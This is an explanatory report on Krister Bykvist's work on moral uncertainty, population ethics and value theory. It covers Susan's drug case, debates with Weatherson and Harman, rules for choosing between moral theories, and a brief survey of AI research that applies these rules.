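# Krister Bykvist on moral uncertainty, population ethics and value theory

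## Why uncertainty about morality should affect what we do

Krister Bykvist is Professor of Practical Philosophy at Stockholm University and a research leader at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He lectured for a year at Cambridge and taught at Oxford from 2001 to 2013, as a fellow of Jesus College, before moving to Stockholm. He has also been a visiting researcher in Uppsala, Toronto and elsewhere. He writes in his institute profile that most of his research deals with uncertainty and change in values and norms. He asks what we owe to future generations, how far consequences determine what is right, what value is and how it relates to attitudes and well-being, and how to act when we are unsure about these questions. He wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It is, by their count, only the second modern book on decision-making under moral uncertainty.

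A good part of his other work concerns consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends solely on how its consequences compare with those of the alternatives. His introductory book *Utilitarianism: A Guide for the Perplexed* appeared in 2010. Hiller and Kahn's *Introduction* to a volume on consequentialism and environmental ethics notes that he uses "utilitarianism" in a sense close to consequentialism in general. He has also written on what counts as an alternative. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) illustrates the problem with a person who can walk or not walk, and who can walk either talking or in silence. Suppose that walking and talking would have the best outcome, not walking the second best and walking in silence the worst, and that if she walked she would keep silent. If we compare only walking and not walking, she ought not to walk,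 because she would walk in silence. If we compare all three courses, not walking is wrong, because walking and talking would have a better outcome. The same theory thus gives opposite verdicts on not walking. Erik Carlson concluded that consequentialists must give up the simple idea that we ought to choose the act whose outcome is better than that of any alternative, and he offered a replacement. *Alternative actions and the spirit of consequentialism* (Bykvist 2002) replied that Carlson's replacement is not a consequentialist theory, and that the simple idea can be kept by building on a proposal by Holly Smith. Philosophers still disagree, and Gustafsson defends a view he traces to Jeremy Bentham, on which the only relevant alternative to an act is not doing it.

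Even when the alternatives are clear, a consequentialist needs to know what the outcomes will be and how good they are, and people mostly know neither. In *Consequentialism, ignorance, and uncertainty*, Bykvist (2020) calls this the "ignorance challenge" and asks whether it is a problem only for consequentialists. Ignorance about values is clearly a problem for others too. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact about the meal and the nets and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which means being unsure what one morally ought to do because one is unsure which moral claims are true, even when one knows the other facts.

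MacAskill and colleagues think that most of us should be in Alice's position on many questions. Ethics is hard, and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. People are also overconfident. Experimental subjects who say they are 98% confident are wrong about 30% of the time. Those figures come from questions with checkable answers, and MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that extending them to ethics is an inference, since moral beliefs can't be scored in the same way. Disagreement seems the better argument because it doesn't depend on experiments. A person who has considered abortion or animal welfare as long as you have might be the one who got it right.

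They use two terms to describe such a person's situation. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1, though their argument does not depend on the exact number. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. An option is permissible on a theory if no other option is more choiceworthy, and otherwise it is wrong.

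### A drug for two patients

Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will survive with a disability, at half the welfare of a healthy life. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will recover completely. If she splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan has to act now. She is certain that welfare simply adds up, but she has a credence of 0.5 that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it counts exactly as much as a human's.

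| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if only human welfare counts | Total if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B: split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| C: all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

On either view, another option is slightly better than splitting. If only human welfare counts, Susan should give everything to Anne, and if Anne's and Charlotte's welfare count equally, she should give everything to Charlotte. Splitting falls short of the best option by 1 on the first view and by 2 on the second, while each of the other options has an even chance of falling short by 50. MacAskill and colleagues judge that it would be morally reckless not to split. This judgement does not depend much on the even odds. If one averages each option's totals, weighted by Susan's credence in each view, splitting is best whenever her credence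 in equal value is between roughly 2% and 96%.

The argument needs more than a ranking. An ordinal theory ranks options but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. Any numbers in the same order represent it equally well, so 3, 2 and 1 would do as well as 50, 49 and 0. An interval-scale theory also fixes how large the differences are relative to one another. Doubling 50, 49 and 0 and adding 1 gives 101, 99 and 1, but the gap between splitting and the worst option is still 49 times the gap between splitting and the best. In general, if CW represents the theory, so does k·CW + c, for any positive k. If both theories were only ordinal, Susan could not call splitting "slightly" wrong. She also has to compare a loss on one theory with a loss on the other, which is easy here because both views count Anne's welfare in the same way. Utilitarians and Kantians share no such unit, so Susan's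 case is easier than most.

The case resembles a well-known example that Frank Jackson gave in 1991, except that Susan is uncertain about a moral fact rather than a medical one. In Jackson's example, a doctor must choose among three drugs. One of the first two would cure her patient and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. The third is certain to cure him almost completely. Claire Field lists three marks of a Jackson case: the agent ought to choose an option that is less than the best, she knows that it is less than the best, and any other choice would be unacceptably reckless.

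According to the book's acknowledgements, the part of the first chapter with Susan's case rests partly on MacAskill's doctoral thesis, many passages of which cited unpublished work by Ord. The replies to objections draw on two papers by Bykvist, the earlier of which is "How to Do Wrong Knowingly and Get Away with It" (2011). For the case itself, the three cite both of those papers and a similar example that Michael Zimmerman published in 2008.

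The other is Bykvist's *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* (2013). What should you do if you think that human and animal lives are both valuable but cannot say how they compare, or if you take the risk of human extinction seriously but are unsure how bad extinction would be? Some philosophers had argued that consequentialists can answer only by radically revising their theory to make rightness depend on the agent's evidence about values. As Hiller and Kahn summarise it, Bykvist's solution is to separate what is morally right from what is rational. The right act is still the one with the best outcome, but a person who does not know which act that is can choose rationally.

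Cecchinato (2023), in *Consequentialism and Climate Change*, doubts that this helps much when the uncertainty is very deep. Suppose that an extra happy life adds no value to the world. Then a world with one person at welfare level 5 is as good as a world with a second person at 5, and as good as a world where the second person is at 10. The second and third worlds must therefore be equally good. But the third is better than the second, since it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The natural way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that extra happy lives add some value, but that leaves open how much. Cecchinato's objection is fair, but it concerns how hard it is to find the rational choice, not whether there is one.

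In *Moral uncertainty*, a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bykvist (2017) remarked on how little anyone had written about the field and noted that philosophers had only just begun to treat the nature of moral uncertainty and its impact on decisions systematically. The book covers both topics, including whether moral judgements are the kind of belief that can come in degrees and which rule a morally uncertain person should follow. It favours maximizing expected choiceworthiness where the theories allow it.

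### A second "ought"

Such a rule is needed only if moral uncertainty affects what Susan ought to do. Brian Weatherson and others suspect that it doesn't, and that she ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if she doesn't know which theory is true.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Susan concludes she ought to split the drug, even though splitting is wrong on both theories in which she has any credence. If "ought" had the same sense throughout, her conclusion would contradict both theories, and she would have to revise her credences. Nobody thinks she has to, so the "ought" in her conclusion must differ from the "ought" of the theories. MacAskill and colleagues add a variation in which Susan can pay $5 for a letter in which her future self, after longer reflection, explains her mature view of chimpanzees. It seems obvious that she should buy the letter. But on either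 theory, buying it and then doing the right thing is worse than doing the right thing and keeping the $5, so the purchase could never be right according to the true theory alone.

They leave open what kind of "ought" this is. It could be a second-level moral "ought", which applies when one is unsure about the first, or the "ought" of rationality, which is the account they develop. They describe a morally conscientious agent, who tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Ordinary decision theory then applies to her preferences and credences as it would to anybody's. Jane, choosing between foie gras and a risotto she would enjoy just as much, thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value but is not sure. The risotto cannot be morally worse and might be morally better, so a conscientious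 Jane orders it. The three use the word "appropriate" to stay neutral between the two readings of "ought". One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it.

Bykvist has taken a firmer view in his solo work. In a note to *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* (2023), an essay for an online textbook, he cites his environmental ethics paper as a defence of the position that a morally uncertain person faces a question about what is rational, but no further question about what is moral, even subjectively. He does not take a side in the essay itself.

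### The charge of fetishism

Weatherson (2014), in *Running risks morally*, holds that there is no wrong of moral recklessness. He accepts that the analogy with Jackson's doctor has some intuitive pull and spends most of the paper resisting it. A central part of his case goes roughly like this:

1. To respond to her moral uncertainty, Susan must want to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to consist in.
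2. A good person wants to help those in need, keep her promises and so on. To care about rightness as such is what Michael Smith called moral fetishism, an unpleasant sort of motive.
3. So only people with a bad motive would follow norms for moral uncertainty, and good people do no wrong in ignoring them.

MacAskill and colleagues give several replies, some stronger than others. One is that even a fetishist can act more or less rationally given what she wants. That is true, but if it were the only reply, the subject would be just a curiosity. A better reply describes someone who must press button A or button B. On one moral theory she takes seriously, both choices are right; on another, A is right and B is wrong. She has no idea why the theories give these verdicts. A decent person would press A, and the only thing she could care about here is doing what is right.

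They also deny that one has to choose between caring about rightness and caring about what makes acts right. A person who cared only about rightness would be deficient, but so would one who cared about promises and suffering but not about whether her acts were wrong, since discovering that an act is wrong ought to change what she cares about. The conscientious agent cares about both, and her concern for each feature matches the wrongness she thinks it might carry. Suppose that A is right on one theory and a major wrong on another, that B is a minor wrong on the first and right on the second, and that she finds the theories equally likely. Her concern to avoid the graver wrong and her concern for the features that would make it grave both lead her to choose B. The argument works, but partly by stipulation, because the match between the two sets of preferences is built into the definition of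 conscientiousness and a footnote assumes that strengths of preference sum. It does establish that a person can take moral uncertainty seriously without being a fetishist.

The strongest reply to Weatherson relies only on what he grants. He allows that one may decently avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. Someone might be sure that compassion is a virtue but unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice, and have to choose between a compassionate act and a macho one. If she may decently avoid the macho act because it might express a vice, she is already responding to moral uncertainty, and decision theory can be applied to her choice. How far this argument extends is less clear. Doubts about a chimpanzee's moral worth do not obviously concern a particular vice such as cowardice, although one might treat them as doubts about whether an act is cruel.

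If a person does not care about morality at all, moral preferences cannot make anything rational for her. For this case, the three appeal to virtue instead. They argue that if she takes a grave moral risk, she does what a conscientious person with her credences would not do, and so acts less than virtuously in that respect, whatever her motives.

Weatherson later generalised his position in *Normative Externalism* (2019), arguing that what matters is living up to the correct principles rather than one's own, so moral uncertainty does not call for the same treatment as factual uncertainty. Field's (2020) review, *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes him as saying that one should follow good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own". According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also presents a dilemma for those who want norms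 relative to the agent's own outlook. They must either let any outlook count, however dreadful, or require the outlook that the agent's evidence supports, which is itself an external standard.

MacAskill and colleagues do not say whether "appropriate" depends on a person's actual credences or on the ones she ought to have. On the first reading, a sincere fanatic may act appropriately. On the second, Susan can be at fault by a standard she does not recognise. They could probably accept either reading, because they never claim that this is the only way to assess people. Huckleberry Finn, who frees his enslaved friend out of compassion while convinced that it is wrong, does badly by their internal standard and well by an external one, and they see no need to choose between the two. Weatherson also objects that the internal standard is not important. The case of Susan is still good evidence against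 him. If she gave Charlotte the whole vial while only 50% confident that Charlotte's welfare counts in full, it would be hard to find nothing wrong with her choice, even if Charlotte's welfare does count in full.

### The regress

If Susan can be unsure which moral theory is true, she can also be unsure how to handle that. The objection, again one of Weatherson's, has this structure:

1. If uncertainty about morality calls for a further norm, then uncertainty about the further norm calls for another one above it.
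2. One can be uncertain at every level.
3. So the search for a norm to act on never ends.

The second premise is ambiguous, and MacAskill and colleagues point to a scope fallacy. Perhaps a person could be uncertain at any given level, but it does not follow that a person could be uncertain at all levels at once. Similarly, any ticket in a lottery could win, but it does not follow that all of them could. MacAskill and colleagues doubt even the weaker claim, because human minds are limited and it is tricky just to work out what uncertainty at the fourth level would be (being unsure how to deal with being unsure how to deal with being unsure how to deal with moral uncertainty).

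They then sketch a hierarchy in which T1 is a moral theory, T2 is a theory of what to do when uncertain about T1, T3 is a theory of what to do when uncertain about T2, and so on. On this view, a person should follow the first theory in the hierarchy that she is not uncertain about. Someone who has never considered a level counts as not uncertain about it, so every actual human being reaches a level that tells her what to do.

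They admit that an agent who was uncertain at every level would get no answer. Christian Tarsney pointed out to them that on this scheme nobody can act on a theory while less than fully certain of it. They call this a bug and do not fix it. They also accept that the ladder applies even to people who don't believe in it, which they describe with John Broome's phrase "strict liability". They add that this is unavoidable, since even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who reject it.

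The scope point defeats the argument as stated, but the ladder is less convincing. A reader who has followed the debate is presumably uncertain about T2, and if she reflects on T3 she will be uncertain about that too. She escapes only at the first level she has not thought about, where she must follow a norm that has never crossed her mind. More reflection sends her up the ladder without giving her better guidance. Tarsney, who also wants to rescue norms for moral uncertainty, defends the suggestion in *Metanormative regress* (2019) that the regress forces us to accept externalism about at least one norm. That seems right, and the ladder is already an instance of it, since it binds the agent to a norm she has never considered. So some norm has to bind us regardless of our doubts about it, but it need not be a first-order moral theory, which gives Weatherson less than he wanted. Bykvist's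 later essay sets the matter aside by assuming an agent with no doubts about the relevant principles of rationality, and calls the alternative "yet another can of worms".

### Blame

Susan knows that splitting the drug is wrong. That suggests a short argument against calling it the sensible choice:

1. If Susan splits the drug, she knowingly does wrong.
2. Whoever knowingly does wrong deserves blame.
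3. So Susan deserves blame for splitting the drug.

Susan seems to deserve praise for not risking something worse, so one of the premises must be false. MacAskill and colleagues reject the second, because a person who knowingly does wrong can escape blame if she has a valid excuse. Susan's excuse is that she has tried hard to find out which act is right, cannot tell, and accepts a minor wrong to avoid risking a major one. She would deserve blame if she ignored how much the possible wrongs differ in severity. Zimmerman has defended the principle that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues replace it with a weaker principle, that she never does what she believes to be wrong *rather than something she believes to be right*. Susan does not violate this principle, because there is no particular option that she believes to be right.

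In "The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty" (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues against excuses of this kind. If moral ignorance excuses people, then someone with monstrous moral convictions seems blameless too, and Hitler might have been certain that he was right. MacAskill and colleagues answer that certainty alone excuses nobody, and that Susan is excused because she considered all the available evidence, moral and empirical, and did her best with it. Harman also argues that anyone who believes their wrong act is morally required already cares too little about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who has done her best to identify those features, and failed, has done all that we can expect.

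This reply is sound for Susan's case, though MacAskill and colleagues could have given a simpler one. Harman's premise concerns people who believe their wrong act is required, whereas Susan correctly believes that hers is wrong. Harman would have to argue instead that having a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare is worthless already shows too little care for chimpanzees, which is a much harsher standard. The reply is thin as a general account of moral ignorance, and MacAskill and colleagues say in their introduction that they treat the question only briefly. Weatherson takes the opposite general view in his 2019 book, arguing that moral ignorance seldom excuses.

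The word "excuse" also fits somewhat awkwardly. We excuse people for things they should not have done, yet the three go on to call Susan's choice commendable. If she ought, in the second sense of "ought", to split the drug, then in that sense she has nothing to be excused for. The excuse covers only her falling slightly short of the true theory's standard, which she could have met only by luck.

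## How to choose when moral theories disagree

Splitting the drug seems right for Susan, but one clear case does not give her a rule for others. MacAskill and colleagues think the appropriate choice depends on how much information a person's theories give her, so no single rule fits every case. They examine three situations in depth.

| What the person has to go on | Rule |
|---|---|
| The sizes of the differences between options on each theory, and a common unit across theories | Maximize expected choiceworthiness |
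| The sizes of the differences on each theory, but no common unit | Variance voting |
| Only each theory's ranking of the options | The Borda rule |

Bykvist defends these rules as a co-author, but according to the acknowledgements, they come from other people's work. The chapters draw on MacAskill's thesis, an article he published in *Mind*, a paper by MacAskill and Ord, and another by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord.

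### Averaging over theories

An option's expected choiceworthiness is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by the person's credence in each:

EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory.

A simpler policy, called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. But what it recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a rival theory, on which she should not. Under this policy, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The rival is now her favourite theory, so she should not kill, although she is as confident as before that killing is right.

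Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the example of Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. She does not know how much more, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. Under this proposal, utilitarianism is her favourite theory, and she has to follow it even when the other 98 theories all disagree with it.

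In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) replies that if the versions of prioritarianism obviously belong together, there is a natural way to count theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it. That is a fair point, but it means giving up the method of counting that he and Torpman proposed, and he does not supply another.

One could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This works in Tracy's case but fails in Susan's, because splitting the drug is wrong on both of her views. Any rule that always selects an option that is best on some theory also rules out splitting it.

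The positive argument for averaging is that we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, and expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, weights the value of each outcome by its probability. We can speak of the chance that a moral theory is true even if moral truths are necessary. Mathematical truths are necessary, and someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7.

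In a better example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be worth spending a lot to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which is absurd. The argument is convincing to anyone who already accepts expected utility theory, but it does not establish that people should be neutral about risk. MacAskill and colleagues say that if a risk-averse rule is right for doubt about facts, it is right for doubt about morality too.

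All of this assumes that the theories share a unit, as Susan's two views do. Gustafsson thinks that without one, exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, since moral theories typically do not include such rates.

### Susan's case under three rules

When MacAskill and colleagues argue for trade-offs, they describe Susan's options only in words, such as "slightly wrong" and "extremely wrong". This report's own arithmetic applies their rules to the welfare totals in her case, with a credence of 0.5 in each view. Options A, B and C have choiceworthiness 50, 49 and 0 if chimpanzee welfare has no value, and 50, 98 and 100 if it has full value.

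| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance voting | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to Anne | 50 | −0.34 | 0 |
| B: split the drug | 73.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C: all to Charlotte | 50 | −0.33 | 0 |

Variance voting rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean) before averaging them. To do this, one subtracts the theory's mean from each score and divides by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If chimpanzee welfare has no value, the mean is 33 and the standard deviation about 23.3, so the options score 0.73, 0.69 and −1.41. If it has full value, they score −1.41, 0.66 and 0.75. Splitting wins comfortably. It also wins under plain averaging, because the two views already have almost the same spread.

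The rescaling discards information about which theory has more at stake. Suppose we multiply every total on the full-value view by 100. Giving everything to Charlotte then has an expected choiceworthiness of 5,000, slightly more than the 4,924.5 for splitting. The variance scores do not change, so variance voting still selects splitting.

The Borda rule also ignores how much better one option is than another within each theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. A therefore scores 2 on one view and −2 on the other, C scores the reverse, and B scores 0 on both, so the three options tie. They would still tie if splitting left Anne with a welfare of 1 and Charlotte with 50, even though its expected choiceworthiness would fall to 26, far below that of the other two options.

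MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties. They rely on a principle called Cancellation, under which all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, a person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. They acknowledge that someone might prefer the middle option as the safe choice, but reply that this would be risk aversion, which they do not build into their other rules. A tie is defensible for someone who has only two opposite rankings, but Susan knows more than that, so she should not use the Borda rule.

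### Deciding without a common unit

The Borda rule is adapted from voting theory, with theories replacing voters and credences replacing numbers of votes. The book motivates it with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent while a crowd outside demands a conviction. She can convict him, order a retrial, or acquit him and set off a deadly riot. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks the retrial first, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first. The last two theories both rank conviction last. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which she is certain is at least second best.

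Many voting theorists prefer methods that elect any candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. Those methods would also choose the retrial. But under them, raising one's credence in a theory can sometimes lead to a result that is worse according to that theory. The Borda rule avoids this problem.

Variance voting aims to give equally likely theories equal influence when there is no fact about which has more at stake. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalizing the gap between each theory's best and worst options, but this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two classes. For example, someone might have 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst option is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Lockhart's method makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that option is on the second, so she may not lie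 to a murderer at her door. Equalizing the theories' variance instead reduces the ban's influence. The book also cites a proof by Cotton-Barratt that a theory's standard deviation measures its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options, which is one way to define equal influence precisely.

Both rules are sensitive to how one counts options. If a bystander can divert a runaway train by flicking a switch either left or right, counting these as two options instead of one can change the Borda rule's result. To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, so dividing an option also divides its size. Tarsney has objected that there may be no natural way to assign such sizes, and that the Borda rule in effect treats ordinal theories as if they measured differences. On the second point, MacAskill and colleagues hold in the book that the scores are only a means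 of reaching a decision and do not represent choiceworthiness. That seems an adequate answer, but the rule still needs sizes for the options, and moral theories do not provide them.

The book reports a further objection from Tarsney. Someone has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that scores options A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 5/9 in a second theory whose scores depend on an unknown fact. The 5/9 is made up of a 2/9 chance that the second theory is true and scores the options 20, 10 and 0, and a 3/9 chance that it is true and scores them 0, 10 and 20. Averaged over the fact, the second theory favours C, and C wins because that theory is likelier. She then learns that the fact is one that makes the second theory favour C, not A. Her credences in the two theories become 4/7 and 3/7, so the first theory prevails and A wins. The rule now selects A even though she has lost a reason to choose it.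 The Borda rule gives the same reversal.

MacAskill and colleagues respond, "very tentatively", by averaging over facts and theories together. The drawback is that a moral theory that tells people to avoid risk no longer influences how they handle risk.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson used to defend My Favourite Theory but now rejects it because of an argument that he extends to the Borda rule and variance voting. In the argument, a person finds two theories equally likely and knows that a new paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. If the paper supports the first theory, she will choose between going up, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and going down, worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, she will face the same choice with the two theories' values swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up in either case.

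Before the paper arrives, however, she can calculate that policy's expected value. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. Always going down is worth 4 on both theories. We can therefore conclude, without comparing the theories with each other, that her plan would be worse than always going down on every theory she takes seriously.

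The book's rules apply directly to the example. With only two options, the Borda rule gives 1 to the option that a theory favours and −1 to the other. Variance voting gives the same scores, because two numbers always lie one standard deviation from their mean. Under both rules, she should therefore go up, which is the option the likelier theory favours.

The book contains two replies to related worries. The first is that whether people should avoid such sequences depends on whether they should look ahead and choose the best sequence, which is a separate issue. This does little to help here, because the rule gives the wrong advice at each step even if the person can look ahead. The second reply concerns cyclical choices. In one example, Jason is hiring, and the Borda rule selects applicant C from A, B and C, but selects B if A withdraws. Such reversals might let someone exploit him through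 a series of trades that he accepts one by one but that together leave him worse off. MacAskill and colleagues call such arguments "of dubious cogency" and cite work by Arif Ahmed. Gustafsson answers that a very minimal form of backward induction, in which a person reasons from her last choice to her first, is enough to rebut Ahmed.

A better reply would be to fix each theory's scale once, over all conceivable options, instead of rescaling it for every decision. MacAskill and colleagues call this the "broad" version of their account. It would block Gustafsson's example, because with fixed scales, going up after the paper supports the first theory makes sense only if a unit on that theory is worth more than two on the second, and going up in the other case requires the reverse. But MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the "narrow" version, partly because nobody can work out where an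 option stands among all conceivable options, and partly for a reason that concerns theories with incomparable values.

### Infinite wrongs and incomparable values

Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we give lying a value of minus infinity on the absolutist theory, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞), which is minus infinity. On this calculation, Doug must not lie, and the answer would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion, which is known as the problem of fanaticism.

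Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the conclusion or having no more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. It would be overconfident to dismiss absolutism entirely when Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, accepted it. Doug should also have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. The rule then assigns minus infinity to both of his options, so it gives no answer.

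Their main response is that infinite values cause the same trouble for factual uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether an infinitely good heaven awaits churchgoers. This preserves the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty but leaves Doug without advice. They also suggest treating absolutism as an ordinal theory. The Borda rule would then apply, and with only two options, Doug's 99% credence would decide his choice. This is a plausible reading of absolutism, since an absolutist has little use for the question of how *much* worse a lie is. But it has the odd consequence that a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong would have little influence on Doug, while a comparable theory on which lying is only a million times worse than letting someone die could still decide his choice.

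Theories that allow no trade-offs between certain values create a similar difficulty, which the book calls infectious incomparability. Suppose someone is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. One could fill in the missing comparisons in every consistent way and call an option more appropriate only if it wins each time. But one of these ways gives the headache a trillion units and the lives one unit, which outweighs utilitarianism even at 0.01% credence. So she could not say that saving the lives is more appropriate.

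MacAskill and colleagues reply that a view with so little comparability within it shares no unit with utilitarianism either. Variance voting therefore applies and gives the two theories the same spread, so the lives easily outweigh the alternative. They think only the narrow version of their account gives a principled solution of this kind. So if they adopted fixed scales to escape Gustafsson's argument, they would need a new answer to infectious incomparability. This is a more serious problem for the account than fanaticism, because other theories of decision do not share it.

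### Practical ethics and moral information

Several philosophers had argued that anyone in doubt about eating meat should avoid it, since eating meat might be gravely wrong and eating vegetables could not be. Chapter 8 warns against such quick arguments. Someone unsure about population ethics should also give some weight to the view that it is good to create happy lives, and some farm animals may have lives good enough to count. The book's rough estimate about charity also depends on how likely a person thinks Peter Singer is to be right that failing to donate is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. If $3,200 saves a child's life, someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give the money, while someone with less than 1% could perhaps keep it.

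Chapter 9 is about how much moral reflection and study are worth. Susan's case illustrates how one might calculate this. If she could learn the truth about chimpanzees before choosing, she would get 50 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 75. Splitting the drug already gives her 73.5, so the knowledge is worth 1.5 units. If she could not split the drug, it would be worth 25.

Later writers have viewed averaging more favorably than its substitutes. Gustafsson objects to its reliance on comparisons between theories but calls it "otherwise compelling", and Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe it as the standard in the literature.

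### Uses in artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence often use these rules to combine the moral views of many people, treating the credence in a theory as the share of people who support it. In an early project, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman trained software agents in simple environments and found that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from commitment to one theory. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes replacing the average with a trimmed mean or a median, and shows that the median avoids fanaticism completely. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank theories by priority, and applies its method to the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

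Szabo and Modgil build expected choiceworthiness into a formal model of a firefighting robot, which can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. Because the robot cannot reliably predict how many people the insulin would save, Szabo and Modgil lower its credence in utilitarianism to 0.2, but only for the insulin option. The insulin then scores 0.2 and the patient 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. Without the adjustment, the insulin would have scored 0.6, and the robot would still have saved the patient.

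In a variant with two forms of utilitarianism, both theories favour the insulin, yet after the adjustment the patient scores higher, by 2.61 to 2.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can reject an option that every theory favours. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A simpler explanation is that the model uses different credences for different options, which the book does not do. Doubt about what the insulin will achieve is doubt about facts, so it should change the estimate of the outcome, not the credence in utilitarianism.

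The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* page lists Bykvist among the researchers at a new centre on the consequences of emerging technologies. According to the page, the questions that industry-driven research neglects include the alignment of technology with "fundamental moral values".

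## What value is and whether moral theories can be compared

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires a common unit, which Susan's two views share but most pairs of theories do not. Establishing one takes intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims that a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Whether such claims can be true depends partly on what value is, a subject Bykvist has worked on for much of his career.

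Sceptics say comparisons of value between theories are meaningless because each theory's unit is arbitrary. Suppose a theory ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. If it ranks B for certain level with an even chance of A or C, then B's value is halfway between those of A and C. Enough rankings of this kind fix the relative size of every difference in value, but they do not fix the unit. So if a theory is nothing more than its ranking, there is no answer to whether a unit of utilitarianism is bigger than a unit of Kantianism.

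MacAskill and colleagues think this argument would also rule out comparisons we understand, such as the remark that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could reply that the remark only describes where each person ranks the act among wrongs. But then someone who half suspects that animals have rights could not reason that ordering chicken risks a *grave* wrong, and that reasoning seems to make sense.

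### Matching theories where they agree

An obvious way to find a common unit, suggested by both Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli, is to look for a point on which two theories agree. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree about the ratio between two differences in value, we may treat each difference as the same size in both theories.

The book tests the idea on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, with a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first. This is the agreement the idea requires, so we can set the gain on one theory equal to the gain on the other. A problem arises when we repeat the comparison with two people aged 64.

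| Age when saved | Utilitarian gain | Prioritarian gain | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 16.5 (18 in the book, which rounds the gain to 0.5) |

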